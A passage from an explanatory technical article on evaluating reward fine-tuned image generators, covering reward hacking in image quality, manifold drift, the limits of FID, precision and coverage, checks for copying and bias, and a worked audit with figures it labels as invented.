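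The KL divergence is a poor substitute for an independent measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a language model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the reward rose, and the logged KL was still below 0.01. (Logged KL is often averaged per token, so the total over a long answer can be larger.) The paper also tracked the correlation between reward and correctness over recent answers, which stayed near zero. For images, a developer could have people rate 100 outputs at each saved checkpoint and calculate the correlation between their ratings and the reward.

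The independent measure also has to detect a loss of variety, which scores for single images can't do. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained generators that reached the same reward as the usual KL-penalised ones with up to 29% more diversity. They measured diversity as the average dissimilarity between images for the same prompt, which takes little enough compute to calculate at every checkpoint. Brightness and saturation take even less. Beltran-Velez and colleagues calculated both from 3,000 images, reusing the same starting noise at each checkpoint so that changes between checkpoints were not due to chance.

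The best time to stop training varies between runs. *ReDiF* (2025) sets the training length for each case by held-out FID, because the reward peaked between epochs 12 and 17 for one group of Stable Diffusion runs but followed different curves on ImageNet. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) points out that early stopping can also end training too soon. A developer who saves every checkpoint can avoid this by training a few hundred steps past an apparent peak, then going back to it if the decline continues.

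### Drift away from plausible images

Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, trace some reward hacking to the way generators learn from pairs. Only a thin set of all possible pixel arrangements looks like images, and they call this set a manifold. DPO for flow models trains the generator to fit the winner of each pair better and the loser worse. Training it to fit the loser worse doesn't specify what it should produce instead, and most directions away from a bad image lead to something that isn't a plausible image. Han and colleagues prove that a small enough update takes an output off the manifold if any part of the movement is perpendicular to the manifold, but they don't claim that every update does this.

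The diagnosis applies most directly to generators trained on a discriminator's best and worst samples, as with GAN-RM. It fits adjoint matching less well, because the target is the old velocity plus a small change towards a higher reward, with no low-scoring sample to move away from. The manifold is also defined by the images that the base generator produces. If that generator draws malformed hands, the developer may want to leave its manifold, and Han and colleagues accept that doing so can help a weak generator.

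The proposed remedy, ThermoDPO, adds a term that keeps the generator fitting the winners. In a toy problem it scored 0.899, compared with 0.629 for ordinary DPO. Adding ordinary training on the winners to DPO scored 0.857, so a developer can get most of the benefit without a new method.

The drift is harder to notice when the reward measures overall appeal, as PickScore does, because the score can rise due to the drift while the images still look acceptable. If the reward only measures whether the text in an image is legible, people soon notice that the rest of the picture looks wrong.

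### After training: what the distances miss

The finished generator needs testing with other encoders and with photographs outside the training set, and Beltran-Velez and colleagues did both. For SiT without guidance, fine-tuning cut the distance in DINOv2 features from 242 to 54 against the training photographs, and from 250 to 71 against ImageNet's validation photographs. Most of the improvement carried over to the validation photographs.

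Even so, a Fréchet distance can't show that a generator has learned to make new images. A program that returned random training photographs would have a distance of almost zero from the training set. The distance also gives little weight to rare, serious faults. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a fault shifts it by 3 in 1% of images, the distance rises by only 0.003, about as much as if every image had shifted by an imperceptible 0.05. FID also depends on Inception's features, which did worst in the encoder comparison described earlier. And if a developer has used FID to choose λ or the checkpoint, or as the reward itself, it is no longer an independent test.

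Precision and coverage separate faults that a single distance mixes together. A fall in precision suggests drift or new artefacts, while a fall in coverage suggests lost variety. To measure coverage, Beltran-Velez and colleagues draw a circle around each real image, extending to its fifth-nearest real neighbour, and calculate the share of real images whose circle contains a generated one. With equal numbers of real and generated images, even a perfect generator scores about 97%, because the five nearest neighbours are all real once in 2⁵ = 32 cases. At λ = 1, REPA's coverage was 94% in Inception features but only 77% in DINOv2 features, so Inception features would have left almost no room to detect further progress. For precision, the circles extend only to the third-nearest neighbour.

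Preference models are weak judges of the same things. HPSv2 did no better than chance on Hong and colleagues' artefact pairs, so the HPSv2 gains that Beltran-Velez and colleagues report are weak evidence about malformed objects. Their gains in ImageReward, which chose correctly 68% of the time, are better evidence. Beltran-Velez and colleagues also found that preference models can give high scores to poor images when the difference between the generators before and after preference training is exaggerated. The resulting images generally had the highest preference scores and the worst fidelity, and at the extreme they were very bright and white.

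### After training: copies and human judges

Copying is a particular risk when there are only a few hundred positives, because a discriminator can memorise them. An early sign is that the discriminator's average logit is higher on its training positives than on held-out positives from the same source. After fine-tuning, the developer can use an encoder that isn't part of the reward to find the nearest training image to each of several thousand outputs, and do the same for held-out photographs to measure how close two images get by coincidence. If the outputs are closer to the training images than the held-out photographs are, or much closer than the base generator's outputs were, the generator is probably copying. Someone should also look at the closest 100 pairs, since an encoder may score two different photographs of the same landmark as near-copies.

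The last test is a blind comparison with the base generator. Judges see both generators' outputs for the same prompts, in random order and with no selection by the developer. They compare single images to check whether quality has improved, and sheets of nine images per prompt to check whether variety has fallen. With 400 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the test can detect a preference of 56% but not one of 52%.

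### Biases and harmful material in the data

A reward for resembling the data also rewards the data's biases. Suppose 90% of the photographs captioned "a doctor" show men, compared with 80% of the generator's images for that caption. Fine-tuning raises the generator's share to 90% at λ = 1, 95% at λ = 2 and 99.99% at λ = 10.

Harmful material can return in the same way. Suppose 0.1% of the training images are violent, and earlier safety training has reduced the generator's share to 0.001%. Violent images are then 100 times as common in the data as in the samples, so an ideal discriminator gives them a logit of 4.6. At λ = 1 the reward undoes the safety training, and at λ = 2 about 9% of images are violent.

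In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) measured bias in the discriminator that NVIDIA trained with StyleGAN3, a face generator. They used the discriminator to score every photograph in its training set and had 300 people label the perceived race of faces with the highest and lowest scores. None of the 100 highest-scoring faces was labelled Black, while Black faces were the largest group among the 100 lowest. Scores rose steadily with brightness. In a second set of faces, collected from the web, men with long hair scored lower than men with short hair, and Black men with long hair scored lowest.

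Grissom and colleagues argue that the training data can't fully explain this, because very bright photographs and pink hair scored highly although both are uncommon in the data. That argument is weaker than it looks, because even an ideal discriminator would score pink hair highly if StyleGAN3 generated it less often than it appears in the data. Under either explanation, fine-tuning a generator on these scores would push it towards lighter faces. The study didn't fine-tune a generator, and its discriminator learned from raw pixels, so a discriminator built on a frozen encoder may behave differently.

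To test for such bias, a developer can compare average logits across groups of images that match in lighting, pose and background. The developer should also measure the share of outputs that show each group, and the share that a safety filter flags, before and after fine-tuning. If a gap appears, the simplest fix is to remove harmful images from the positives and balance the groups within each prompt. GAN-RM's safety experiment showed that the choice of positives can also reduce harmful output.

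### A worked audit

All the figures in this example are invented. A team wants better animal pictures and trains a discriminator on 20,000 photographs from a photography site. It fine-tunes its generator at λ = 1 and measures FID against the same photographs. It measures coverage against a separate collection that is closer to what its users ask for. Judges compare sheets of nine images from the fine-tuned generator with sheets from the base generator.

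| Measure | Base | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| FID against the positives | 9.0 | 6.1 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Coverage of the separate collection | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Judges preferring the new sheet | – | 60% | 55% | 42% |
| Close-ups of the animal's head | 40% | 58% | 74% | 85% |

Reward and FID are best at the last checkpoint, but coverage is best at the first, which the judges also prefer. When judges see single images, they choose the last checkpoint's over the base generator's in 57% of comparisons. The individual images have therefore improved, and the problem is a lack of variety.

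The last row shows how the samples lost variety. The team finds that close-ups make up 70% of the positives but only 40% of the base generator's samples, so the discriminator has learned to reward close-ups. FID did not reveal this because the team measured it against the same positives. The calibration test the team had skipped gives b = 0.5, which means the logits are twice as large as they should be. With these logits, the formula for the optimum puts close-ups at 89% instead of 70%.

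Halving the logits would therefore not be enough, since close-ups would still rise to 70%. The team should first match the positives and negatives on framing, so that close-ups no longer get a higher reward, then retrain the discriminator and test its calibration again. It should also replace the FID reference with photographs from the separate collection. In the next run, it should stop when coverage falls at two checkpoints in a row and return to the best checkpoint. Until then, it should release the checkpoint at 1,000 steps, provided that checkpoint passes the checks for copies and harmful material.
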